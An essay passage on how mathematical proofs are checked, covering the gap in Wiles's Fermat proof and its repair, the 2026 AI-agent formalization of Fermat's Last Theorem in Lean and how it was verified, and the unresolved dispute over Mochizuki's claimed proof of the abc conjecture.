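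Late in August, Katz asked a question that Wiles at first thought was innocent. Wiles faxed an answer, but neither that nor a further fax satisfied Katz. By the end of September, Wiles knew that something was really wrong with the construction. In *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, Wiles (1995) thanks Katz and Illusie for the questions that "led to my discovery of the problem". So the referees got stuck, as Greiffenhagen's interviewees often did, and Wiles found the reason.

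For the next two months only a small group knew about the problem. Wiles tried several natural modifications, but each created a new difficulty elsewhere. Rumors spread, and other mathematicians asked for the manuscript so they could try to fix any error themselves. In early December Wiles announced that the calculation of the upper bound for the Selmer group was "not yet complete as it stands", but that he expected to finish it soon.

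Rubin and Silverberg were about to publish their report on the lectures and could still specify which results the gap affected. The proof of Fermat's theorem depended on the missing bound. The gap did not affect another of Wiles's theorems, which gave the first infinite collection of genuinely different modular elliptic curves. The reduction to Selmer groups and the switch from 3 to 5 were also unaffected.

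### The repair

Richard Taylor, a former student of Wiles, joined him in January 1994. They spent months trying to repair the Euler system, then tried to build a new argument around the prime 2, but that attempt failed in late August. Wiles was ready to give up on the Euler system, but Taylor still wasn't convinced it was beyond repair. In September Wiles examined it one last time, mainly to state precisely why it failed.

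On 19 September Wiles saw that he could instead complete the approach he had abandoned in 1991. His work on Flach's method had made him aware of a special class of extra primes, and at the Cambridge conference Ehud de Shalit had told him about a result for such primes. Generalizing that result gave Wiles what his old approach had lacked. He and Taylor spent the next few days checking the details.

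The new argument still proves that R and T are the same, but it does so by temporarily making both rings larger. Faltings describes it for the prime 3:

1. Choose r extra primes, each leaving remainder 1 after division by 3^n. Here r is the number of elements needed to generate R.
2. Allow the representations and the modular forms to behave less strictly at those primes. This gives larger rings, R₁ and T₁.
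3. Repeat this with larger and larger n. In the limit, both rings become the ring of power series in r variables, so they are equal.
4. Impose r equations that undo the extra freedom. The same equations turn R₁ back into R and T₁ back into T, so R and T are equal too.

This handles what Faltings calls the minimal case, where the primes at which the curve degenerates can already be detected modulo 3. Wiles extended the result to the other cases by showing how much each side of his numerical test can change when the missing primes are added. Together, these steps bound the Selmer group without an Euler system.

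Wiles and Taylor released two manuscripts on 25 October 1994. Wiles's long paper contained the main proof but relied on a short joint paper for one property of the rings T. Rubin (1994) announced the manuscripts in *update on Fermat's Last Theorem* and called the new approach significantly simpler and shorter than the old one. A small number of people had already seen them, some for a few weeks, but Rubin still recommended caution for a little longer. The *Annals* published both papers, about 130 pages in total, the following May.

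Faltings writes that Wiles and Taylor's paper "does not close this gap but circumvents it", although people often say that they closed it. The distinction matters because the original step turned out to be extremely hard to complete. More than 20 years later, Loeffler and Zerbes (2015), in *Iwasawa theory for the symmetric square of a modular form*, still called Flach's work a "fragment" of an Euler system and reported that nobody had managed to build a full one by his methods.

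Mathematicians have since approached the problem in other ways. In *An Euler system for the adjoint of a modular form* (2023), Loeffler and Zerbes constructed an Euler system from different geometric objects, but their bound holds only up to an unknown power of the prime, and Wiles had needed an exact bound. Marco Sangiovanni Vincentelli and Christopher Skinner found another construction, which *New perspectives on p-adic regulator formulae* (2026) describes as working in the opposite direction from the usual one. According to Kim's *On the adjoint Selmer groups of semi-stable elliptic curves and Flach's zeta elements* (2024), their construction leads to the equality of R and T, but only for representations called ordinary.

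Kim's own method stays closer to what Wiles tried in 1993. It uses Flach's classes to build a related structure, a Stark system, that gives the exact size of the Selmer group but involves an unknown constant. To recover the theorem Wiles needed, one must show that the prime in question does not divide this constant. Kim proves that this is equivalent to the theorem itself, so Katz had evidently asked for more than a routine detail.

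### What has strengthened the proof since 1995

Faltings simplified part of the new argument almost at once, and an appendix to the joint paper includes his version. Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor then wrote a long account of the whole proof, with further simplifications. Anthropic's 2026 formal proof follows that account, so it checks the repaired argument, not the one Wiles presented in Cambridge.

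Wiles had proved the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture only for semistable elliptic curves. Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Diamond and Taylor extended his method to prove it for all elliptic curves with rational coefficients. Their proof was published in 2001, after Times Higher Education had reported it in *Elliptic curve conjecture is solved*. The Taylor–Wiles method has since become a standard way to prove that Galois representations come from modular forms.

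This is close to what De Millo, Lipton and Perlis meant by a social process. If the central argument were wrong, people who rewrote it, taught it and adapted it to harder cases would have had many chances to notice. These checks are not fully independent, though, because the 2001 theorem builds on Wiles's methods and later authors rely on many of the same older results. Readers also tend to concentrate on what is new. People working toward a formal proof later found a flaw in much older background work by Norbert Roby.

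### Why this refereeing succeeded

Katz missed the gap when he followed the lectures in the spring of 1993. He found it that August, with no more expertise than before, when he was reading the same construction in a manuscript and didn't move on from a line until he understood it. The leading experts at Cambridge, who had no manuscript to read in this way, were enthusiastic about the proof and also missed the gap.

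This seems to me to favor formal checking more than it may first appear.

Katz found the gap by insisting on a justification for every line, and a proof assistant also requires one. Comparing the result with experts' expectations would not have exposed it, because the result was true. Wiles would have had to supply the same missing argument if he had tried to write the construction in a formal language, but that wasn't practical in 1993, when most of the mathematics he was using had not been formalized.

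Supporters of expert scrutiny can reply that the existing system worked. A referee, Katz, found the gap before publication, and within months mathematicians knew which results depended on it. Katz also had to understand the subject well enough to see that Wiles's answers were inadequate. A kernel could have rejected the incomplete proof, but Wiles would not have learned from the rejection whether the idea was hopeless or how to replace it. He found the replacement while trying to understand why the construction failed.

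The case is much weaker evidence about ordinary refereeing. July and August have about 44 working days, so Katz spent roughly 350 hours on the manuscript if he worked eight hours a day. That is about 35 to 45 times the average of eight to ten hours that Greiffenhagen's interviewees reported. Illusie helped him, Wiles answered questions daily, and five other reviewers had their own parts to check. Journals can't arrange this for most papers. A typical referee with one day to read a trusted author's extension of a published method could easily have accepted the construction.

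## The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Katz went through Wiles's manuscript line by line, but he could take most of the results it cited on trust. A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has to include proofs of those results too, all the way down to the axioms. About ten years after Wiles published his proof, the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed making a formal one. The theorem was also on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 formalization challenges, and it was the last of them to get a formal proof.

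### The human-led work

People began with the exponents that need the least machinery. Best, Birkbeck and colleagues (2025), in *A complete formalization of Fermat’s Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean*, formalized a result of Kummer's from the nineteenth century. Kummer's argument factors x^p + y^p with the help of a complex number ζ whose pth power is 1:

x^p + y^p = (x + y)(x + ζy)(x + ζ²y) ⋯ (x + ζ^(p−1)y).

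If this product equals z^p and the factors have nothing in common, unique factorization would make each factor a pth power, apart from multipliers called units. Lamé and Cauchy had wrongly assumed that factorization was unique. The class number measures how badly unique factorization fails, and equals 1 when it holds. Kummer saw that the argument still works if p does not divide the class number, and such primes are called regular. For p = 23 the class number is 3, so factorization is not unique, but 23 is still regular. The smallest irregular prime is 37.

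The harder half of the proof, where p divides x, y or z, needs a lemma of Kummer's about units. Many proofs of the lemma use theory that Mathlib didn't have, so the team used old theorems of David Hilbert's, most of which they had never heard of. The result took about 10,000 lines of Lean. The team also found that Mathlib's definition of a basic object, the ring of integers, was correct but made Lean run a slow and pointless search every time it came up. Mathlib now uses a different definition.

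The paper has a mistake in a part that the team had not yet formalized. Kummer also found a test for regularity that uses the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions. In the paper's version, p is regular if it divides none of the denominators of B₂, B₄, …, B_(p−3). The word should be "numerators". For example, 37 is irregular because it divides the numerator of B₃₂. No prime p divides those denominators, so the printed test would make every odd prime regular, and the paper's main theorem would then prove all of Fermat's Last Theorem. This is obviously a misprint, since the same paragraph correctly lists 37, 59 and 67 as irregular. Still, six authors and the referees missed it, and nobody could have proved the printed version in Lean.

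Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, began a larger project in 2024, with £1 million from a British research council over five years. He promised the council only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s, which the project assumes for now. According to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, Richard Taylor planned nearly all of the route in discussions with Buzzard. This route is a modern variant of the original proof that avoids the theorems of Ribet and of Langlands and Tunnell. People review every change, and parts useful to others go into Mathlib.

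Two months into the project, Buzzard wrote on his blog, Xena, that it already had one interesting story, which concerned divided powers. In ordinary algebra one can divide x^n by n!, as in the series for e^x, but in arithmetic modulo a prime p this is impossible once n reaches p, because n! is then zero. Divided powers are a family of operations that substitute for x^n/n! and obey the rules it would obey. They are part of the foundations of crystalline cohomology, a tool for studying equations modulo p, and the modern proof relies on it.

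Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández were formalizing this theory from Norbert Roby's work of the 1960s when Lean rejected one of his arguments, which turned out to be wrong. Later authors had cited Roby for the result, so for a while Buzzard knew of no correct proof of something that the whole subject depended on. He never seriously thought the theory was false, since mathematicians had used it for decades without trouble. Brian Conrad then found a different proof in an appendix to a book by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus. When Buzzard told Ogus, he replied that the appendix also had several errors, but that he thought he could fix them.

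Decades of use had shown the result to be sound, as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis could fairly say, but had not exposed the flaw in its proof. People who use a theorem test its conclusion, so a flawed proof of a true theorem can go unnoticed for as long as nobody rereads it. A referee of a new paper that used the result would have had no reason to reread Roby's paper.

### The run of August 2026

In an April talk, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) still described autoformalization, or formalization by AI, as something that might help in the future, but four months later AI had formalized the whole proof.

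Anthropic's first attempts failed. Its Claude agents had some early success but then, according to Anthropic, lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The attempt that succeeded used Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Columbia's DAPLab (2026) explains that a proof of this size is too large and interconnected for any single agent. Prove2Me keeps a shared map of statements and how they depend on each other. An agent can prove a statement by assuming several simpler ones, which other agents then work on.

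The run began on 7 August and reached the final theorem on the evening of the 17th. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with excerpts from Claude's reasoning, reports that people wrote one line of Lean, the statement to be proved, and occasionally commented on priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". Dozens of agents wrote the other statements, checked one another's statements, and proved them.

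The agents followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's account of the argument that runs from Frey's curve to Ribet's theorem and that Wiles completed. Ribet's step requires that the points on Frey's curve that give zero when multiplied by p contain no smaller system that the Galois symmetries preserve. Barry Mazur's results guarantee this. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of this part, and they finished it that night.

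In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard notes that the Anthropic agents' version of Mazur's argument covers only primes 17 and above. The smaller odd primes are all regular, so the 2025 proof covers them. The agents also adapted 106 files from the regular-primes project and Buzzard's own project, so they did not start from Mathlib alone.

The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, in roughly 13 million lines of code. This is more than five times the size of Mathlib, but much of it is repeated because each theorem has its own self-contained file. About a fifth of the lines in those files are copies of declarations found elsewhere, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 places. The run produced about six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that these would cost $300,000 at the list price of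 a comparable public model. Anthropic used an internal model and presumably paid less.

### What each check rules out

Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved at about 10 pm on 17 August. When someone on the team asked whether the whole theorem was now formalized, a Claude agent replied that it was too early to say so. The platform had checked each proof separately, assuming that the statements used in that proof were true. It could therefore have accepted a circular argument, in which two proofs each assume the statement the other is meant to prove.

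Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning, and a day later built them as a single Lean project. That build fails if `sorry` appears anywhere or if the final theorem depends on any axioms except Lean's three standard ones, so it would fail if the proof were circular or cited a published result without proving it. The files therefore contain proofs of the theorems of Mazur, Ribet, Langlands and Tunnell, at least in the cases required for the argument.

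These checks do not show whether the final statement correctly expresses Fermat's Last Theorem. In the Lean code that Asher reproduces, the statement is that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Comparator confirmed that this exactly matches the statement in a reference file that imports only Mathlib. The build also derives Mathlib's own version of the theorem from this statement.

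Fermat's theorem is unusually easy to check in this respect because its statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. The proof contains thousands of definitions, including those of elliptic curves and modular forms, and the agents may have got some of them wrong. But none of those definitions appears in the final statement, so a mistake in one could not change what the theorem means. It could only make an intermediate result less useful, and the agents would still have had to derive the statement above from that result.

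The kernel might still have accepted something it should have rejected. Comparator replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel, and Anthropic then ran it through nanoda, a separate kernel written in a different programming language. Nanoda accepted every declaration. A disagreement between independent kernels can expose a bug that would go unnoticed with only one (Lean, 2026). Anthropic had modified nanoda slightly to make it faster, and published the changes. The files are public, so outsiders can repeat the check with other kernels, such as lean4lean and nanobruijn, without relying on Anthropic's copy of nanoda.

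### Buzzard's check

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code before the announcement. He tried to compile it in a sandbox, since unfamiliar AI-written code could in theory delete his files, but his machine quickly ran out of memory. He later recalled on Xena that he told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. The code took nearly 20 times as long to compile there as Mathlib does, and comparator accepted it. Anthropic reports that a clean build takes almost six hours on hardware of this size.

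Buzzard also looked for signs of cheating. According to The Next Web, he had an AI agent flag every line in the repository that was neither a definition nor a proof. It found about 100, which he read and found to define a harmless tactic, a shortcut for writing proofs. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely and that the code plainly develops the mathematics the proof needs.

He had good reason to look. Five days after the announcement, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that made Lean report a bogus short proof of the theorem as checked. The bug was in every stable version up to 4.33.1, including the ones Anthropic had used. According to The Next Web, Buzzard also offered the reassurance that OpenAI's models had reviewed Lean's code and found no soundness problem in the version concerned. The Trail of Bits discovery makes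 a clean AI review of that kind weaker evidence. Nanoda's acceptance of the proof is better evidence, because a trick hidden in the 13 million lines would have had to work on two separate programs.

Buzzard's check is valuable because he knows both Lean and the mathematics, and has no obvious reason to favor a project that overtook his own. But few mathematicians have a machine that can compile the proof, and Buzzard had to borrow Anthropic's. For now, most people who believe that the proof compiles are relying on someone else's report, much as they would with a referee.

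### Whether the run found errors in the literature

Buzzard has said that formalization made him more paranoid about the literature than most number theorists are. The timeline doesn't mention any more bad arguments in the literature, though given the Roby episode one might expect a formal proof of this size to turn some up. The false statements that the timeline describes were drafted by the agents.

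One false lemma was found about an hour and a half before the end. A Claude agent had approved the lemma, whose proof argued roughly that two maps were equal because they became equal after multiplication by r. That doesn't follow, just as 1 and 7 are different hours on a clock face even though doubling either gives 2. Another agent objected, and the first rechecked its reasoning and found the mistake. Earlier that day, a reviewer had caught a different false lemma by computing a case that the first reviewer had only argued about.

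A mistake of this kind could not have made the final theorem false, because nobody can prove a false lemma in a sound system. But it could have wasted a lot of the agents' time, which was the main reason for reviewing statements before anyone tried to prove them.

On the eighth day, a Claude agent's computation seemed to conflict with a proposition in Ribet's 1990 paper. In the computation, a certain symmetry left each of a finite set of special points in place, but Ribet's result implied that the symmetry permuted them. The agent redid the computation and found that it had overlooked a twist and that Ribet was right.

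Two days after the announcement, Justin Asher compared selected parts of the published papers with the Lean code more systematically, using one AI agent to compare the statements and a second to challenge the first agent's report. Asher found many differences in scope and wording, but none that established an error in the papers or the code.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the literature behind Wiles's proof is free of errors. Asher looked only at a selection. Anthropic's timeline is a set of excerpts, mostly chosen by Claude, and nobody has independently checked its mathematical remarks. The agents also had to prove statements, not report bad arguments. If a published proof didn't work, they could look for another way without deciding whose fault it was.

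The agents did change some of the arguments. On the fifth day, an agent needed to classify certain objects on a shape made of two lines glued together at several points. It got stuck on the geometric argument, so it used a theorem of John Milnor's to describe the objects on each line separately and then match them at the points where the lines meet. Elsewhere, the agents used an argument from Mazur's 1977 paper, although Claude's impression was that people usually cite his 1978 paper here. These were sensible choices, and there is no sign that the arguments they replaced were wrong. But a formal proof provides little evidence about whether a published argument is correct if it uses a different one.

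### What the formal proof adds

Hardly anyone doubted Fermat's Last Theorem before August 2026. Buzzard was 99.9 percent sure that the proof was right, and he thinks most number theorists were 100 percent sure. In his opinion, mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from the formal proof. The announcement "hardly caused a stir", according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

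A rough calculation supports him. If we treat Buzzard's remaining doubt, 1 in 1,000, as doubt about the theorem itself, and assume that a false theorem would have a 1 in 100 chance of passing all the checks, then passing them reduces the doubt to about 1 in 100,000. But almost nobody was worried about the original risk. The same checks would be far more useful for a theorem that experts thought only 50 or 90 percent likely to be true.

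Buzzard's verdict may, however, understate what the formal proof adds. Referees and later readers concentrated on the new ideas of 1995, and Roby's work is an example of how problems in the older results beneath them can go unnoticed. For one route to the theorem, the formal proof replaces trust in thousands of pages of background with kernel-checked arguments, which no referee could have provided.

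Lean's versions of the theorems of Ribet, Wiles, Mazur, Langlands and Tunnell are restricted to what the route needs, and according to the project's documentation, none of them "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". The definitions can differ too. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor call an elliptic curve modular if it has a certain geometric relationship to a modular form. In the Lean files, a curve is modular if the two sequences of numbers match at suitable primes. Mathematicians know that these definitions are equivalent, but Asher did not find a proof of this in the code. A number theorist who wants the geometric version still has to get it from the ordinary literature.

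So the formal proof confirms that the theorem is true and that the strategy works in the form that Darmon, Diamond and Taylor gave it, but it does not verify every line of Wiles's 1995 papers.

The formal proof doesn't help much with understanding either. Anthropic removed the agents' notes before publishing the code because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, and many lemma names are machine-made. The code is unlikely to go into Mathlib as it stands. Over 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, and Mathlib does not currently accept AI reviews and already has around 3,000 open proposals for changes, more than 600 of them active in the review queue. The code is also fragile. Moving it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 meant repairing 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files individually. Buzzard is continuing his own project, which is supposed to produce a document that lets people explore the modern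 proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will make one.

The run is also weaker evidence of how AI would handle a new and doubtful paper than its speed suggests. The agents worked from an exposition that three leading number theorists wrote after Wiles and Taylor got around the 1993 gap. They could look up which hypotheses mattered and why the prime 5 needs special care. When an agent got stuck, it had excellent reason to believe that a correct argument existed, so it could keep looking until it found one. A referee or an agent stuck on a new manuscript wouldn't know that a correct argument exists.

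## Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture and the failure of experts to agree

In 2007 the French mathematician Lucien Szpiro, whose work on elliptic curves had helped inspire the abc conjecture, announced a proof of it. Other experts soon found a mistake, and Szpiro withdrew the claim.

Disagreements about a wrong proof usually end quickly. In the discussion under Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025), a commenter who signs as DL describes pointing out eight to ten errors in other people's claimed results over ten years. The authors typically resisted for a couple of days, then agreed that there was a gap and spent a couple of months trying to fix it. Shinichi Mochizuki released his proof of abc in 2012, and he and his critics still disagree about whether it has a gap.

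### Four papers and an early correction

In August 2012, Mochizuki, of Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS), released four papers and submitted them to a journal. They develop what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), and the fourth ends with his claimed proof of the abc conjecture. According to Project LANA (2026), a group that hopes to examine the theory in Lean, number theorists around the world took an immediate interest but found the papers extremely hard to check. The papers were long and full of new terminology, and they relied on a vast body of Mochizuki's earlier work.

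In October 2012 Vesselin Dimitrov and Akshay Venkatesh told Mochizuki that an inequality in the fourth paper was too strong to be consistent with known results about extreme abc triples. Mochizuki acknowledged the mistake and replaced the inequality with a weaker one that still implied the abc conjecture. Readers can compare a conclusion with known examples without following the hundreds of pages that lead to it. But the corrected inequality no longer conflicted with the examples, so checking whether it was justified required reading the argument.

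Over the next few years Mochizuki's colleagues wrote surveys and held workshops in Kyoto, Beijing and Oxford, but few outsiders were convinced. Slashdot's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture*, a repost of part of a 2018 magazine article, quotes two comments from December 2017. Brian Conrad wrote that nobody outside "Mochizuki's orbit" would say, even off the record, that they were confident the proof was complete. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago wrote that mathematicians hesitated to say there was a problem because they couldn't point to a definite error. Greiffenhagen's interviewees described the same kind of stalemate between a single referee and an author.

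### The inequality that the proof depends on

An abc triple gives rise to an elliptic curve, y² = x(x + a)(x − b), just as a counterexample to Fermat's theorem does. At each prime where the curve degenerates, a number called q measures how badly it degenerates. Adding the contributions from all these primes gives a total size, D. In the triple 3 + 125 = 128, for example, 125 is 5³, so the prime 5 contributes three times as much to D as it would if it divided only once, but 5 appears only once in the radical either way. A good enough upper bound on D in terms of the radical therefore implies the abc conjecture.

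To get such a bound, Project LANA explains, it would be enough to show that D hardly grows when one multiplies it by some whole number N greater than 1. Suppose that

N · D ≤ D + C

for some fairly small C. Subtracting D from both sides gives D ≤ C/(N − 1). If 4D were at most D + 30, for instance, D could be at most 10.

For a few special curves, mathematicians can prove an inequality like this using an ordinary map between curves that replaces q with a power of q. Almost all curves lack a suitable map, so Mochizuki instead takes two copies of the arithmetic surrounding a curve, which he calls Hodge theaters. He then matches certain powers of q in the first copy with q in the second, and calls this matching the Θ-link.

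The link can't preserve all of arithmetic. Reciprocity Project's *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* illustrates this by computing how much taking powers disturbs addition. Fourth powers preserve multiplication, since 2⁴ · 3⁴ = 6⁴, but not addition, since 1⁴ + 1⁴ = 2 and (1 + 1)⁴ = 16. Mochizuki therefore links only weaker structures, such as multiplication without addition.

Weaker structures can still carry useful information. Project LANA's toy example pairs the ordinary integers with polynomials whose coefficients are remainders after division by 3. In both systems, every nonzero element is 1 or −1 times a product of primes (for polynomials, ones that don't factor further). Matching the primes of one system with those of the other gives a dictionary for multiplication. The dictionary fails for addition, since 1 + 1 + 1 is 3 in the first system and 0 in the second. But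 it works for greatest common divisors, which can be defined using multiplication alone. Mochizuki needs something similar to hold, at least approximately, for the sizes of objects in his two Hodge theaters.

Theorem 3.11, in the third paper, gives a procedure for describing the powers of q in the first copy using only what the two copies share. This loses some information, so the procedure produces a range of possible regions instead of one definite answer. Corollary 3.12 then states an inequality:

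−|log(q)| ≤ −|log(Θ)|.

The left side measures the size of an object built from q, and the right side measures a region large enough to contain all the possibilities. The corollary implies abc, and both supporters and critics of the proof accept that part of the argument.

Approximate formulas that Scholze and Stix give for the two sides show why the corollary would be so powerful. The formulas depend on a prime ℓ, which is usually large, but the smallest permitted value, 5, keeps the arithmetic easy. The link then involves the powers q^1 and q^4, whose exponents average 2.5. Let Q be the size of the object built from q, and let d be the quantity on the radical's side of the bound. Ignoring smaller terms, the corollary becomes

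−Q ≤ 1.5d − 2.5Q,

which simplifies to Q ≤ d. This is the kind of upper bound that abc requires, and it depends on having 2.5Q on the right but only Q on the left.

### The objection of Scholze and Stix

In March 2018, Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn, who later had a theorem of his own checked in Lean, and Jakob Stix of Goethe University Frankfurt spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. That July, Scholze and Stix concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that "there is no proof" and that small modifications would not rescue the strategy. They placed the error near the end of the proof of Corollary 3.12, where Mochizuki interprets the preceding discussion in the corollary's notation and concludes that the inequality holds.

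The objection is about how to compare sizes in the two Hodge theaters. Each has its own copies of the real number line. The Θ-link matches an abstract generator in one theater with an abstract generator in the other, but does not preserve which power of q the first one represented. To get an inequality between ordinary numbers, Mochizuki has to convert all these number lines into a single one.

This is a little like changing money through several currencies and back into the first. If you end up with four dollars for every one you started with, the exchange rates were inconsistent. Scholze and Stix drew a diagram of the conversions and found one consistent way to make them all, but it removes the factors of 1 and 4. If you put a factor of 4 back in to recover the fourth power, going once around the diagram multiplies every size by 4.

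Without those factors, the inequality in the example becomes

−Q ≤ 1.5d − Q,

or 0 ≤ 1.5d. This is true, but d is never negative anyway, so it puts no limit on Q.

Scholze and Stix raised this at the end of the fourth day. On the fifth and last day, Mochizuki replied that the conversions do agree, up to a "blurring" caused by the information the procedure loses. Scholze and Stix answered that the blurring would have to be at least of order ℓ², which would make the inequality useless.

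Scholze and Stix also couldn't see how the more advanced parts of the theory would help. Mochizuki replaces a curve by its fundamental group, which describes how other curves can cover it. But he had proved that, for the curves in question, the group determines the curve. Scholze and Stix concluded that replacing the curve by its group gave him no extra freedom.

### Mochizuki's reply

Mochizuki says that Scholze and Stix merged things that the theory has to keep apart. *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (Mochizuki, 2025) gives an elementary example. If someone decides that 2 and 3 are the same number, then 1 + 2 = 3 turns into 1 + 3 = 3. The contradiction comes entirely from identifying 2 with 3, not from a defect in addition. He argues that, in the same way, a failure in the simplified theory implies nothing about the original unless someone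 proves that the two are logically related.

Scholze and Stix offer no such proof. They admit to "certain radical simplifications" and acknowledge that readers might accuse them of removing the interesting mathematics. They defend the simplifications partly on the grounds that Mochizuki accepted some in Kyoto and couldn't convince them that the others were wrong. They also write that they are certain the problem would remain with every subtlety restored, but Mochizuki can fairly point out that they haven't proved this.

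But Mochizuki's example is easier to judge than his proof, because everyone knows a fact about 2 and 3 that fails if they are treated as the same number. Scholze and Stix report that making the obvious identifications in IUT caused no problem that a different choice would have solved. A convincing answer would include a statement that holds while the copies are separate, fails once they are merged, and is needed in the proof of the corollary. They say that a week of discussion produced no such statement.

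The two sides also disagree about who has to prove what. Mochizuki cites the European Mathematical Society's code of practice, under which mathematicians should publicly claim new theorems only if they can provide full details soon. He applies this to his critics, who he says have ignored repeated invitations to continue the discussion. The rule applies at least as well to someone who claims to have proved abc. As O'Neil argued in 2012, other mathematicians have no duty to work out what that person means. Mochizuki has to supply the missing explanation to show that the published papers contain a proof, though Scholze and Stix would need a stronger argument than the one they have published to show that IUT could never prove abc.

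Project LANA's examination of the dispute partly supports each side. The group, whose core members include Hoshi, agrees that the conversions in the diagram are inconsistent and that repairing them would weaken the inequality too much to prove abc. But in its reading, Mochizuki gets the inequality by computing the size of the same object in two ways, once directly and once through Theorem 3.11. Both computations end on the same side of the link, so he isn't comparing sizes across it. The inconsistent diagram therefore does not by itself show that his strategy fails.

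The strategy requires the two computations to be compatible, and Project LANA has no proof that they are. Its members haven't decided whether the difficulty is a real gap or their own lack of understanding. Still, the group is committed to neutrality and includes one of Mochizuki's closest colleagues, and it got stuck at the same step from theorem to corollary as Scholze and Stix. This is good evidence that the published argument doesn't justify the step, but much weaker evidence that the step can't be justified.

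### Publication in Kyoto

Mochizuki had submitted the papers to *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* (*PRIMS*). His own institute runs the journal, and he was its chief editor. Because of this conflict of interest, the journal excluded him from the decision and set up a special committee to handle the papers. Two of his colleagues at the institute, Masaki Kashiwara and Akio Tamagawa, announced the acceptance in April 2020, more than seven years after he submitted them. The papers appeared in a special issue in 2021 and fill just over 700 pages.

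These arrangements kept Mochizuki from judging his own work, but the decision stayed with a journal whose home institute was the center of support for IUT. Sending the papers to an unconnected journal would have avoided this, but its editors would have needed referees who understood the theory, and most people who did were close to Mochizuki.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia whose blog has followed the dispute for years, described the situation in *Latest on abc* as "completely unheard of", since a leading journal was going to print the proof even though specialists had openly called it flawed. Scholze said that his judgment had not changed. Critics sent the editors a record of an online discussion in which he had explained his objection again, and the editors went ahead with publication. Referee reports are confidential, so outsiders can't see how the referees responded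 to the objection.

Some mathematicians still treated the question as open after the journal published the proof. The entry *Mochizuki's corollary 3.12* in nLab, a reference wiki, describes the published corollary as a conjecture.

In 2022 a second journal, the *Kodai Mathematical Journal*, published a paper based on the theory, in which Mochizuki, Hoshi, Ivan Fesenko and two other colleagues used a modified version of IUT to derive a form of abc with explicit constants. The abc conjecture implies Fermat's Last Theorem for all exponents above some unknown threshold, and the explicit constants set that threshold at 1.615 × 10^14 for prime exponents. Earlier work had already covered the smaller exponents when the exponent divides none of x, y and z. When it divides one of them, a recent estimate by other mathematicians let Mochizuki and his colleagues lower the threshold to 257, and results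 from the early twentieth century cover the remaining exponents. If IUT is correct, this is a new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The theorem is true whether or not this proof works, so its truth is no evidence for IUT. The second round of refereeing also adds little evidence, because the new paper relies on the theory in the first four. Its referees could have checked all the new estimates correctly and still have passed an invalid proof. Mochizuki nevertheless counts the fifth paper when he describes IUT as five peer-reviewed papers in two internationally recognized journals.

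### Joshi's programme and Boyd's report

Kirti Joshi, a number theorist at the University of Arizona, thinks both sides are wrong. Mochizuki's argument needs several different versions of the same arithmetic, which Mochizuki calls arithmetic holomorphic structures. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) argues that Mochizuki never adequately shows that two or more such structures exist. He says that Scholze and Stix recognized this problem but wrongly concluded that there couldn't be many of them, and that his own work constructs them. Joshi (2024) claimed to complete the proof of abc in a preprint marked as work in progress.

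The idea comes from the study of surfaces. Two surfaces can be indistinguishable if one allows only the maps of complex analysis, which preserve angles. Classical Teichmüller theory avoids this problem by also allowing maps that distort angles by a limited amount. Joshi says he has found the arithmetic counterpart of these maps.

Neither side has accepted Joshi's work. Mochizuki rejected it in March 2024, and in his 2025 report he compares it to the hallucinations of AI chatbots. Woit writes that Scholze disagrees with Joshi too, and that all the experts he has asked are pessimistic. Woit hopes Joshi will submit the proof to a reputable journal, whose referees could either find the flaw or vouch for the proof.

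Joshi replied in an open letter to Woit of 1 November 2025 that he had fixed the problem Mochizuki raised. He wrote that he had sent the revised papers to both Mochizuki and Scholze in October 2024 and had heard no objection since. That doesn't show they agree, because busy people often don't reply to a long manuscript they expect to be wrong. But Joshi has a fair complaint, because an author can't answer anonymous experts who give no mathematical reasons.

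James Douglas Boyd, who runs the research and interview site SciSci Research, interviewed Mochizuki at length and then published a critical report in September 2025. Boyd presented the dispute as one about labels. In his view, the links in IUT equate things that are not equal, and Mochizuki avoids the resulting contradictions by labeling the two sides differently and assigning them to different mathematical "universes". Boyd later compared this to splitting a faulty line of code between two computers so that neither shows an error message, whereas Scholze and Stix ran it on one. He expected most mathematicians to keep rejecting the proof of abc, but hoped that they could develop the underlying geometry without it.

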